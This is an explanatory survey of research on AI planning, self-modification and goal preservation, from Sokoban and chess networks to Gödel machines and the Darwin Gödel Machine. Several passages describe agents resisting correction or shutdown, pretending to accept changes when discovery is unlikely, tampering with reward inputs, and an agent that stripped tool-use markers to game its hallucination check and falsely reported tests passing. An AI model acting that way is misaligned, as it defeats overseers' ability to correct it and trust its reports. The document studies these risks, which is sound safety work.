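*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive. It reports evidence of planning in even the smallest models it tested, though weaker than in larger ones, and finds that planning increases with training to follow instructions. The researchers could change a planned rhyme, or the planned answer to a question, by adding an average difference in activations. The title of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also links planning to model size.

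The disagreement may come partly from differences in the interventions used. Adding a strong rhyme signal shows that a model can respond to one, but the model might not normally produce or use such a signal at that point in the text. Patching the line break tests more directly whether the model depends on that position, but it could miss a plan stored elsewhere.

Even in Gemma-3-27B, choosing a word early does not require search. The model could select the first suitable rhyme and write towards it. Patching showed that the model used the stored rhyme, but not that it had compared possible endings.

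### Could the objective be pointed elsewhere?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim in their 2025 paper that DRC is a mesa-optimiser. They argue that it plans internally and that the strength of the signals along a route acts as a learned measure of value. They note that this measure, unlike the training reward, ignores the length of the route, but they regard the difference as harmless.

There is strong evidence that the network plans, but weaker evidence that it has a separate objective. The successful edits changed the route but not which squares the network treated as targets. The attempt to change which target came next was closer to changing a goal, but it worked only 4.6% of the time, and success would only have changed the order in which the agent visited legitimate targets.

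A better test would edit the grids that mark the targets so that they mark other squares. If the network then drew routes to those squares, avoided walls on the way and chose between alternatives, it would have a destination that researchers could change without altering the rest of the process.

Even this would be more limited than the warehouse planner's objective, which the manager could simply reverse. DRC starts drawing lines from the targets because its weights respond directly to how targets look. Its aim may be so closely tied to its method that no change to its activations could make it keep boxes away from targets. In that case, it would compare routes without having an objective that could be redirected.

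The chess experiments provide less evidence of an objective. The interventions made Leela less likely to find the winning move, but they did not make it look ahead towards a different result, such as losing as quickly as possible. The experiments therefore show look-ahead, and perhaps some comparison, but they do not demonstrate that Leela has an objective of its own.

Researchers can replace a language model's planned rhyme with another, which looks more like redirecting a goal. But a planned word is a single outcome, and none of the rhyme experiments showed a model using a function that scores outcomes to choose between possible lines.

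All these tasks are narrow, and the Sokoban network is tiny by current standards, with about 1.3 million parameters. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise a goal.

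## What would a perfect optimiser do if it could rewrite its own objective?

A mathematical model, unlike a study of a trained network, can assume that an agent has a utility function. If such an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility and can edit its own program, it could give itself a different utility function, perhaps one that is much easier to satisfy.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that a perfect optimiser would almost always leave its objective alone. It still has its current goal when it considers a change, so it judges the change by that goal. A successor probably won't work towards that goal unless it has the same one. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a fault in its program or a suggestion from an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would destroy the books it now values, so it has good reason to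 guard against such a change.

The agent has reason to make some other changes to itself, such as adopting a faster algorithm, which would help it for as long as the agent runs. But a mistake that alters the goal would do harm for just as long, so Omohundro expects the agent to study its own workings carefully before it edits them.

An agent doesn't have to be designed to protect its utility function. The makers of a chess robot intend it to win games, and it protects its utility function as a means to that end. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard objects to Omohundro's word "drives" for such tendencies because it suggests separate motives that might conflict with the utility function. He prefers "unintended instrumental actions". To predict such an action, we have to ask whether it would increase the agent's particular utility function. For instance, an agent whose utility rises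 with people's health has no reason to gather resources in ways that make people ill.

Omohundro's argument relies on the agent foreseeing how its successor will behave and judging that behaviour by its current goal. If either assumption is false, the agent may rewrite its goal.

### Actions that also choose the next agent

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter turned the argument into a mathematical model. An action in the usual model affects only the environment. In theirs, each action has two parts:

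action = (what to do in the world, what to become next)

The second part selects the agent's next policy or, in another version of the model, its next utility function. An agent that selects its current policy or utility function again stays as it is.

An agent that changes its utility function also changes its policy, because its later choices will serve the new function. It can reach any policy this way, by adopting a utility function that rewards only the actions that policy prescribes.

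The agent picks its next policy from a list of named policies, such as computer programs. The list cannot include every possible policy, because each policy is itself a rule for picking from the list, and there are always more such rules than names. Otherwise, the agent in this model has more freedom than a real one would have. It can switch to any policy on the list at any step, and it knows which of its actions would change its policy. This extra freedom is useful for a safety result, because an agent that rejects harmful changes when all of them are available will also reject them when only a few are.

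### Three ways to value a rewrite

The agent chooses by comparing the values of its possible actions. Once an action can change the agent, its designers have to settle two points that the usual formula leaves out. One is whether the present utility function or the future one scores what happens later. The other is whether the agent expects its present policy or its new policy to choose its later actions. The paper considers three kinds of agent:

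hedonistic: Q(a) = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

ignorant: E[uₜ + γV(π)]

realistic: E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, γ is the discount factor, uₜ is the agent's present utility function, and uₜ₊₁ is its utility function after the action. V(π) is the value of everything that follows if the agent keeps its present policy π, and V(πₜ₊₁) is the value if it switches to the new policy. The ignorant and realistic agents also use uₜ to calculate V, while the hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have at that step.

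The paper's example is a highly intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives after each entry, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designers want it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug in the interface that lets it type a certain command to change its utility function to a constant 1, whatever happens on the board.

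Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. We can leave out the step on which the agent types the command and count from the next one. If the agent plays on, it earns 0.6 a step, which is worth

0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9² × 0.6 + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6

After the rewrite, the agent would have no reason to prefer a good move to a bad one. Suppose its play would then earn only 0.1 a step, worth 1 in total under the original function. The three agents evaluate the choice differently.

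| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present | New | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent gets 10 because the new function gives every step a score of 1, and 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. It need not be wrong about any fact. It may know that it will start losing, but it scores the lost games with the new function, which gives them the maximum score.

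The ignorant agent scores the future with its original function, as its designers would want, but it wrongly assumes that it will play as well after the rewrite as before. It therefore expects the rewrite to make no difference, when typing the command would actually get it 1 instead of 6. Even a tiny reward for typing the command would be enough to make it do so.

The realistic agent foresees that using the bug would lead to bad play, and it scores that play with its current function. It therefore refuses to use the bug, although it knows about it and could use it at any time.

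### What the theorems prove

By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent that always sets its utility function to a constant 1 does at least as well, by the hedonistic formula, as it would under any other policy. Utility at each step cannot exceed 1, and the rewrite secures a 1 at every step, for a total of 1 / (1 − γ). The rewrite is strictly better unless the agent already expects a utility of 1 at every future step.

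The same result holds if the agent correctly predicts how its new policy will behave, so better foresight would not fix a hedonistic agent. The paper warns that such an agent might care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. Or it might be indifferent to being shut down. The paper does not work out which would happen in which circumstances.

Theorem 15 is about the ignorant agent. The ignorant formula gives equal values to two policies that act identically in the world and differ only in one change they make to the agent. The agent predicts its later actions from its present policy, which does not take earlier changes into account, so it predicts the same future in both cases and scores it with the same function.

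An agent that is ignorant of how its actions can change it may damage itself by accident. The paper mentions a Mars rover that runs into a rock and harms its own computer. If a route over the rocks is slightly shorter, an ignorant rover has a reason to take it, because it predicts that it will drive just as well afterwards. Agents will typically be ignorant in this sense if their designers assume that actions affect only the outside world, as in the dualistic picture.

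Theorem 16 formalises Omohundro's argument. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as measured by the original utility function.

The proof moves forward one step at a time, starting with an agent whose current policy chooses the best actions by the original function. Each of those actions includes a choice of successor. If a successor would choose badly after some possible observation, that flaw lowers its expected value, because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero. For example, a successor worth 6 after most of the opponent's replies, but only 4 after a reply that the agent expects 1% of the time, has an expected value of 5.98. The agent could do the same thing in the world but keep a policy without the flaw, which is worth 6. An agent that chooses optimally will therefore never pick the flawed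 successor. The successor it does pick will also choose optimally, so the argument applies again at the next step.

The theorem still allows some changes, such as the agent rewriting itself to run faster or adopting a successor that would play badly in positions that will never come up. The designers can also permit such changes, since they do not need to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. Such a penalty would be hard to write without also penalising useful self-modification.

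Much of the result follows from the definition. The realistic formula measures expected utility by the original function, and the paper calls it "nearly tautological" that an agent maximising this will do well by that function. The theorem adds that no chain of rewrites can gradually lead the agent away from the original function. The result also requires a perfect optimiser, because an agent that reasons imperfectly might choose a flawed successor by mistake.

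### Hibbard's agent and the Gödel machine

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar result. His agent chooses the best combination of an action and a successor policy at each step, and he showed that it always chooses itself as its successor. A strictly better successor would have to do better after at least one possible observation. But the original agent would choose the best available combination after that observation, so no successor could do better.

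Hibbard assumed that the discount factor stays constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. He thought the last assumption reasonable because an agent has no reason to bother with a change that gains nothing.

But that assumption about ties makes the result weaker than it looks. Under Hibbard's rule, even the ignorant chess agent, which values both options at 6, would leave itself unchanged, although it doesn't know that the rewrite would ruin its play. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* drops the rule and lets agents break ties in any way. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged, while the paper's Theorem 16 shows that no optimal policy of a realistic agent makes a harmful change. Designers need this stronger result if they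 cannot choose which optimal policy the agent follows.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, took a different approach and described an agent that changes itself only after it has proved that the change will help. Its initial program has two parts. One interacts with the environment, and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial program, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove this statement about each of them:

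utility of making this rewrite now > utility of leaving the program as it is

Once it has a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of leaving the program as it is, which includes the chance that the proof searcher will find a better rewrite later. So if the axioms are consistent, the machine won't accept a small improvement when it would do better to keep searching for a bigger one.

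A Gödel machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to its current one. A Gödel machine playing chess would have to prove that 1 is greater than 6 before typing the command that sets its utility to 1. Like a realistic agent, it takes the effects of a rewrite into account and scores them with its current utility function.

An optimiser that keeps its goal may still change other parts of itself. Schmidhuber describes environments in which repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the most reward. There, the machine might delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, because that software only slows it down.

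Requiring a proof means that the machine must pass up some rewrites that would help it, because, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. With limited time and memory, the machine will pass up many more. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version, in which the machine makes a change once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. In either version, if the axioms are false, for example because the designers misdescribed the hardware, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

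### The disadvantages of keeping an objective

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter judge an agent by its original utility function, which they assume captures what the designers want. If the designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent will defend the mistake. It lacks what AI researchers call "corrigibility", a readiness to accept correction.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose owners want it to play draughts as well. The robot resists because it would play less chess. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the change would halve its reward from chess, from 0.6 to 0.3 a step. Changing is then worth 3 to the robot and not changing is worth 6, so it has the same kind of reason to refuse its owners' update as it had to refuse the command that would have ruined its play.

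Designers might deny the agent access to its own code. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* lists ways an agent that understands it has code could get round this. The agent could break into the computer it runs on, use a robot to operate a programmer's console, manipulate the programmers, or build a new agent with the code it prefers. The entry's example is an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips and whose code includes a shutdown procedure. Running that procedure would mean fewer paperclips, so the agent has a reason to remove it.

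A realistic agent may also stop learning what people want. Suppose designers give an agent a provisional utility function and plan for it to adopt better ones as it learns about human values. The agent judges any replacement by the provisional function, so keeping that function permanently usually scores best. This problem arises when learning changes the utility function itself. A fixed function that referred to whatever people turn out to want would give the agent a reason to keep learning.

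Exploration can suffer in a similar way. Designers often make an agent try actions that look inferior, in case its beliefs about the world are wrong. For example, a chess agent might have to make a random move once in every twenty turns. It expects most of these moves to lower its score, so a realistic agent may remove the rule and never discover that it has misjudged an opening. It would still run some experiments because, as Schmidhuber points out, an experiment can have a higher expected utility than doing without it if the agent can use what it learns. But an agent that runs only the experiments it expects to raise its utility may explore too little to correct a badly mistaken view of the world.

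Finally, an agent can keep its utility function but corrupt the inputs to it. Suppose the chess agent finds another bug, which lets it alter the program that calculates its rewards so that it receives 1 at every step. Its utility at each step is still the reward it receives, so by its original function this is worth 10, compared with 6 for playing on. A realistic agent would alter the program. Theorem 16 still holds, because the agent hasn't changed its utility function.

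Omohundro describes the same weakness in a robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without winning any games. He advises designers to define utility by what they want to happen in the world.

Hibbard tried to do this by having the agent calculate utility from its learned model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. One of his examples amounts to predicting a two-way switch, which keeps each setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 for each correct prediction, and it can replace its view of the switch with any picture. If it watches the real switch, it predicts three steps out of four correctly and the other correctly half the time, so it averages 0.875. If it replaces the view, it can only guess and averages 0.5,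 so it keeps watching the real switch.

Hibbard proved this only for simple examples. The incentive also depends on the world being partly unpredictable, since an agent that could predict everything would not need to keep watching. Later research on reward tampering has explored other designs.

### When changing a goal serves it

Omohundro recognised from the start that an agent could sometimes have a reason to change its utility function. In his talk he gives three cases, which he thinks are unusual.

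A perfect optimiser might change its own utility function in three cases. The first is when the function refers to itself. If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best by overwriting that function with zero. The second is when the function takes up a lot of memory, and the agent might delete parts that it expects never to need. The third is when the agent could be attacked. It might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off, and show its new utility function to possible attackers, who might not otherwise believe that it would retaliate.

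The model excludes these cases, so they do not contradict the theorems. It assumes that an agent's changes to itself affect utility and the environment only through the agent's later actions. A utility function that refers to itself breaks this assumption, and so does a rival who can read the agent's code. The model also assumes that storing a utility function uses no resources.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that changes an agent makes to its utility function to influence others could be common. An agent may serve its old utility function better by adopting a new one than by only behaving as if it had, because others may respond to the function itself. For example, if a villain can scan the agent's mind and will destroy everything it values unless its goal changes, imitating an agent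 with a different goal won't prevent the destruction.

An agent usually makes such a change only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and those others can see at least part of its utility function.

The paper illustrates this with an AI system that wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers become afraid of it and consider turning it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but once it no longer feared them, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off.

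The system also considers pretending to change. The chess robot could face a similar choice. Suppose its owners will switch it off unless it takes up draughts, so that refusing is worth 0 and accepting is worth 3. Pretending to accept is worth 6 if they believe it and 0 if they find out. Pretending is then the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. The threat therefore gives the robot a reason to accept correction only if its owners can reliably check that it has done so.

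Omohundro describes other bargains of this kind. An agent that is short of money might accept payment to promote a company's products, and one that has lost a war might agree to change part of its goal to avoid being destroyed. In each case, the agent gives up part of its goal because it expects to lose more of that goal by refusing.

How much an agent would change its own goal depends on its power relative to other agents. Miller and his co-authors think that an agent much more powerful than everyone else would have no need to change its goal, while one with a few strong rivals would probably make some changes. If many equally capable agents were competing to survive, each might have to give up almost all of its original goal, and their utility functions could become nearly identical. That would conflict with the strong orthogonality thesis, named in the paper's title, which holds that in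 any environment almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The argument is theoretical, and it depends on agents being able to inspect one another's goals well enough to detect most cheating.

Once an agent has made such a change, Omohundro's original argument applies to its new goal. In the story, the AI system eventually becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but that is no longer its goal. Instead, it uses a lot of computing power to look for any mechanism its earlier self may have hidden to restore the old utility function.

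## Do agents keep their objective when they rewrite themselves imperfectly?

A perfect optimiser will turn down a successor worth 5.98 if it could have one worth 6. A slightly careless agent may accept the worse one, and that flawed successor will then choose the next version. The errors might grow with each rewrite or stay as small as they were at the start.

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak work out how much worse an imperfect agent can perform when it can modify itself. They use the model from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and give the agent one of four flaws. It may make suboptimal choices, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily. Only suboptimal choices can do more damage over time.

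### Why carelessness can compound

The paper measures the loss at a given step by comparing the value the agent will obtain from then on with the best value it could still obtain. As in the chess example, the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and its discount factor is 0.9, so the highest possible value is 10.

Suppose an agent's choices at step 1 cost it at most 0.01 of that value. This sounds strict, but discounting makes distant losses look small. At step 1, a loss at step 50 counts for only 0.9⁴⁹ of its size, or about 0.6%. The agent could therefore accept a successor that will lose 1.7 at step 50. For an error of ε, the general limit is

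loss at step t ≤ min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term caps the limit at the most the agent can lose. With these numbers, the limit is 0.01 at step 1 and 5 at step 60, and it reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67.

The proof constructs an agent that comes close to this limit. The agent can take one of two actions, which earn 1 and 0. Each version hands over to the next on a list. The first 66 versions choose the action that earns 1, and all later versions choose the other. The agent therefore gets no utility from step 67 onwards, but the loss discounted to step 1 is only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error.

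The flaw compounds because each version can pick a successor with a slightly larger error than its own. An agent with an error of 0.01 can accept a successor with an error of 0.01 / 0.9, or about 0.011. That successor can accept one with an error of about 0.012, and so on.

An agent that never rewrites itself could also go wrong at step 67 if its program contained an instruction to do so. But the paper compares self-modifying agents with a fixed program whose choices stay within 0.01 of the best in every situation. An agent that starts with such a program may lose this protection by replacing it.

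### Why wrong knowledge does not compound

The other three flaws are errors in what the agent knows or values, and the paper assumes that such an agent still optimises perfectly. The earlier theorem then implies that every successor it picks will also be optimal by the agent's own slightly wrong standards, so successors inherit the error without adding to it.

If the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, the agent may underrate a good option by 0.01 and overrate a worse one by the same amount. It then gives up 0.02 at every step, for a total of

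2ε / (1 − γ) = 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2

This limit is the same at step 1 and at step 1,000.

Wrong beliefs can cost more because the errors in a forecast build up as the agent looks further ahead. If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by 0.01, its probabilities for the next ten observations together may be wrong by almost 0.1. The limit is

2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) ≈ 1.65

The agent makes a fresh forecast at every step, so this loss does not grow as the agent runs.

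If an agent uses a discount factor of 0.89 when the correct one is 0.9, the paper's formula limits its loss to about 0.69.

| Flaw | Worst-case loss at step 1 | At step 30 | At step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices, with an error of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 10 |
| Utility function wrong by 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Beliefs wrong by 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

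Suboptimal choice has the lowest limit at first and the highest from step 50 onwards. If an agent has all four flaws, its limit is the sum of the four, and only the part due to suboptimal choice grows.

### How worrying is the worst case?

These limits describe a worst case. The agent in the proof always picks a bad successor as soon as it can do so and still count as nearly optimal, while an ordinary careless agent might often pick a good one. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would perform this poorly, but they want guarantees for powerful systems, and their result shows that a nearly optimal first version is not enough to guarantee good behaviour later.

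They also looked at random errors, though only for wrong knowledge. In one simple environment, an agent with random errors of 0.01 in its utility function still loses 0.05 on average, a quarter of the worst case. They suspect that suboptimal choice would behave similarly in more realistic models, but have not proved it.

The formula limits only the average loss over everything the agent might observe, so a particular observation can lead to disaster much sooner than the formula suggests. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a warning light comes on after the first step. The agent might choose a successor that works perfectly unless the light comes on, but obtains no further value if it does. The loss would then be 9 units of value, but the expected loss is only 0.009, so an agent with an error of 0.01 could choose this successor.

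The result keeps the earlier model's assumptions about self-modification, including that the agent can make any change at any step. It also assumes that nobody corrects the agent and that the agent makes no allowance for its own carelessness. An agent that knew it was careless might be more reluctant to rewrite itself, although Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about this would be prone to the same errors.

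The assumption about discounting matters most. Judged from step 1, the agent never loses more than 0.01, so designers who cared as little about the future as the discount factor implies would have no reason to object. The loss is a problem if they care about step 67 as much as step 1, and used a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit reaches its maximum only at step 918.

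When an agent deteriorates, the model cannot distinguish a change in its method from a change in its objective. A successor that gains no utility by the original standard may have a bug, or it may be pursuing a different objective very competently. The loss is the same in both cases, but the competent successor could be much harder to stop.

### When a useful change makes learning harder

An agent can also damage its method while its objective stays the same. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that learn from limited data and can change how they learn. They describe a "utility-learning tension", in which a change raises the agent's utility on the data it has but weakens its ability to generalise from it.

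One of their examples is a program that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes, using the sign of a polynomial. The numbers could be sensor readings, and the classes "normal" and "faulty". With degree 1, the program can switch between normal and faulty only once as the readings increase. Each extra degree allows one more switch. With degree 9, the program can fit any ten different readings perfectly, even if someone labelled them by tossing a coin, so a perfect score on ten readings would be no evidence that it could classify an eleventh.

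If the program's utility depends on how well it fits those ten readings, it has a reason to keep raising the degree until the fit is perfect. The agents in the paper must prove that a change will raise their utility before they make it, much like a Gödel machine. This doesn't prevent overfitting, because the proof concerns utility on the data the agent already has.

Wang and colleagues use a standard measure of a learner's flexibility, the VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way, which is 10 for polynomials of degree 9. Their main theorem covers guarantees that hold whatever process generates the data. Such a guarantee exists if and only if all the rules the agent could reach by rewriting itself, taken together, have a finite VC dimension.

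Limiting each version's flexibility separately isn't enough. An agent might use only one fixed rule at a time, which is as inflexible as a learner can be, but if it could replace that rule with any other, its flexibility would be unlimited.

The paper sorts self-modifications into five kinds, according to whether they change the learning algorithm, the rules the agent can represent, its architecture, the computer it runs on, or the procedure that approves further changes. Switching to a faster computer of the same general type leaves the amount of data the agent needs roughly unchanged, but switching to one with a small fixed memory can make a learnable task unlearnable. If the agent's rules have become too flexible, changing its learning algorithm cannot fix the problem.

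As a safeguard, the paper proposes two "gates" that every change must pass. The new version must do better by a clear margin on data it did not train on, and its rules must stay within a family fixed in advance. Suppose the test data measure error rates to within 1 percentage point, and the designers want every accepted change to reduce the true error rate by at least 2 points. The measured rate must then fall by at least 4 points, because the measurements of the old and new versions could each be off by 1 point. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30% and the best rule in the permitted family has 10%, it can make at most ten changes.

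An agent that could edit these gates might weaken them, because they sometimes block changes that would raise its utility. Wang and colleagues admit they have not solved this problem. They suggest either putting the gates outside the agent's control or requiring that any change to them keep the same limit on flexibility.

Learning can succeed without the worst-case guarantee that the theorem concerns. Large neural networks are often flexible enough to fit randomly labelled data, yet they do well on new cases when trained on real labels. The proof that an agent would keep making itself more flexible also assumes a utility function that directly rewards flexibility. Without that reward, an agent with no limit on its flexibility could still become too flexible, but the theorem does not show that it will.

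### Could an agent become impossible to correct?

The same three researchers apply this argument to safety in a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). They argue that a self-modifying agent should remain "teachable", meaning that people's corrections can still change how it behaves in general. An agent that passes every test today might have changed itself so that it would hardly respond to a correction tomorrow.

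This paper divides the learner into five parts in a different way:

- what it can represent
- how it updates on new information
- how it decides which changes to accept
- what it remembers
- what it treats as reward

The objective enters through the last of these. According to Wang and colleagues, most safety methods focus on the reward or on monitoring the agent's state, but an agent can become unteachable through changes to any of the first three. It might lose the ability to represent a concept such as deception, and then treat each correction about deception as an isolated exception. It might give less and less weight to human corrections while continuing to learn from its task reward. It could also start rejecting any change that would make it easier to correct.

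A realistic agent resists correction because correction would reduce its utility. Here, the agent may have no incentive to resist, but corrections no longer have much effect on it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two problems can combine, since an agent that loses utility whenever people correct it has a reason to make itself less responsive to correction.

Their evidence is a small experiment on a simulated classification task. They trained one learner up to a fixed limit and let another continue to 2.4 times as much total adjustment. The two learners were almost equally accurate (91.7% and 91.5%). The researchers then gave both the same brief corrective training, which raised accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points for the first learner and 0.44 for the second.

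This is very weak evidence of drift. The difference is 0.06 points, while the reported spread in each result is more than 0.3 points. Neither learner modified itself, because the researchers decided how long each one trained. Wang and colleagues call the experiment a toy illustration. A proper test would let an agent rewrite itself many times and measure its response to the same correction after each rewrite.

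### A coding agent that edits its own code

Some systems already edit their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The system starts with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. A separate program then scores the new version on a set of coding problems.

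The agent can change its tools, its prompts and the way it organises its work. It cannot change the language model's frozen parameters or the outer program, which runs the tests and chooses which versions to develop further. That program keeps every version that can still edit code and may choose any of them, but it favours those that score well and have few descendants.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ordinary engineering. For example, the agent gave itself a tool for replacing part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and it learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model pick the best.

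These gains also appeared on a different test and with a different language model. The version that developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot problems, about twice as many as the original agent. When the researchers replaced its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19% for the original agent with the same newer model. The version that developed on Polyglot gained less when tested on SWE-bench, where it solved 24.5% of the problems.

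Self-modification itself seems to have helped. In a comparison run where the original agent, rather than its improved versions, made all the changes, progress soon slowed. Progress was also worse when the system kept only the latest version, because one bad change made all later changes harder.

Keeping old versions also protects against the compounding errors in Tětek and colleagues' model, where an agent that picks a bad successor can't return to an earlier version. Twice in the run on SWE-bench, an ancestor of the best agent scored lower than its own parent, but its descendants later outscored both. But the archive can only protect against faults that lower the score.

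### The agent that removed the evidence

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to deal with a fault in the language model. When the model had a lot of text to process, it sometimes made up the use of a tool and its results. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect imaginary tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model must have been imitating a tool. The researchers scored each version from 0 to 2, and one reached 1.67 legitimately, partly by improving how it detected imaginary tool use.

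Another version reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had tampered with the scoring process by removing the markers from its records, despite instructions not to change them. The checking program found no markers, so it wrongly reported that the problem was gone.

It is less clear that the agent meant to cheat. It could not see the checking functions, and the comments in its new code describe the change as a move to a more structured format. It may have removed the markers while tidying up. The outer program would have favoured that version either way, since it used only the score. Selection can therefore spread a harmful change that no version of the agent intended.

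Zhang and colleagues also report that agents exploited the score more often when they could see the checking functions. This suggests that some agents did aim at the score, because their behaviour changed with what they knew about it. Some exploitation continued even when the functions were hidden.

### One agent editing another

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar process, except that the agent edited a different agent instead of itself. This lets researchers study how well AI systems improve agents while keeping the editor constant.

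The editor can rewrite the other agent's prompts, tools and code. It can look at training examples and detailed records of the agent's attempts, and it can request a limited number of evaluations, usually eight. VeRO, the software that supervises the process, saves every version and prevents the editor from reading the final test questions, altering the tests or switching the agent to a stronger language model.

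The most successful editor on average, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced these results over three runs:

| Task | Original agent | Best edited version, average |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that take several steps) | 7% | 26% |
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service with tools) | 38% | 55% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 61% | 73% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 60% | 64% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 87% | 86% |

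The edits helped most on tasks that required tools and barely helped on tasks that mainly required reasoning. Even with up to 32 evaluations, the editor barely improved results on the science and mathematics questions. Some of the gain on GAIA may be luck, because that task had no separate test set for checking the version that did best in validation.

Improvements did not always carry over to other models or tasks. One edited version for the retail task, developed for a smaller model, raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 55% to 79%. But a version developed for GAIA lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on that task from 26% to 21%. In another test, an editor working on GAIA added an elaborate tool for checking answers. The change was legitimate and raised the agent's GAIA score by almost 6 percentage points, but it lowered its SimpleQA score by nearly 18 points because the extra checking got in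 the way of simple questions.

The choice of measure also mattered in a test on 89 long tasks in a computer terminal. One editor reduced the number of tasks on which the agent crashed or ran out of time from 41 to 27. But the agent completed 27 tasks, the same number as before, because it failed in other ways instead. Another editor raised the number of completed tasks to 33, but that result came from a single run, and the editor had practised on the same tasks used to measure its success.

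Ursekar and colleagues built the restrictions into VeRO because editors without them may contaminate the evaluation or exceed their budget. They say leaked answers remain a risk, since an agent that finds them could raise its score without getting better at the task. The gains are therefore more trustworthy when neither the editor nor the agent has seen the tests before.

### Did the objective change?

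In both experiments, the system changed its method, but people chose the tests and the system could not rewrite the rule that turned test results into a score. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its markers also left this rule intact but changed the records it relied on, much as a realistic chess agent might alter the program that calculates its rewards.

Prompts make the distinction harder to draw. In VeRO, the main type of editor changed prompts in more than half of its attempts after the first. Many such changes affect only the method, such as telling an agent to read a file before editing it. But if an editor replaced "fix the fault" with "make the tests pass", the agent would have a different objective, and its score might go up. Neither study measured whether the agents' objectives drifted like this. To find out, researchers could give successive versions of an agent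 tasks in which passing the tests and fixing the fault require different actions.

Some other systems are freer to edit themselves. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves. This freedom gives a system more ways to improve, but it also brings its edits closer to changing the rules that determine what counts as an improvement.

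If an agent could also edit those rules, its score might keep rising while it became worse at the original task. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring designs in which a part of the system that the agent cannot modify evaluates the rest and can halt it.

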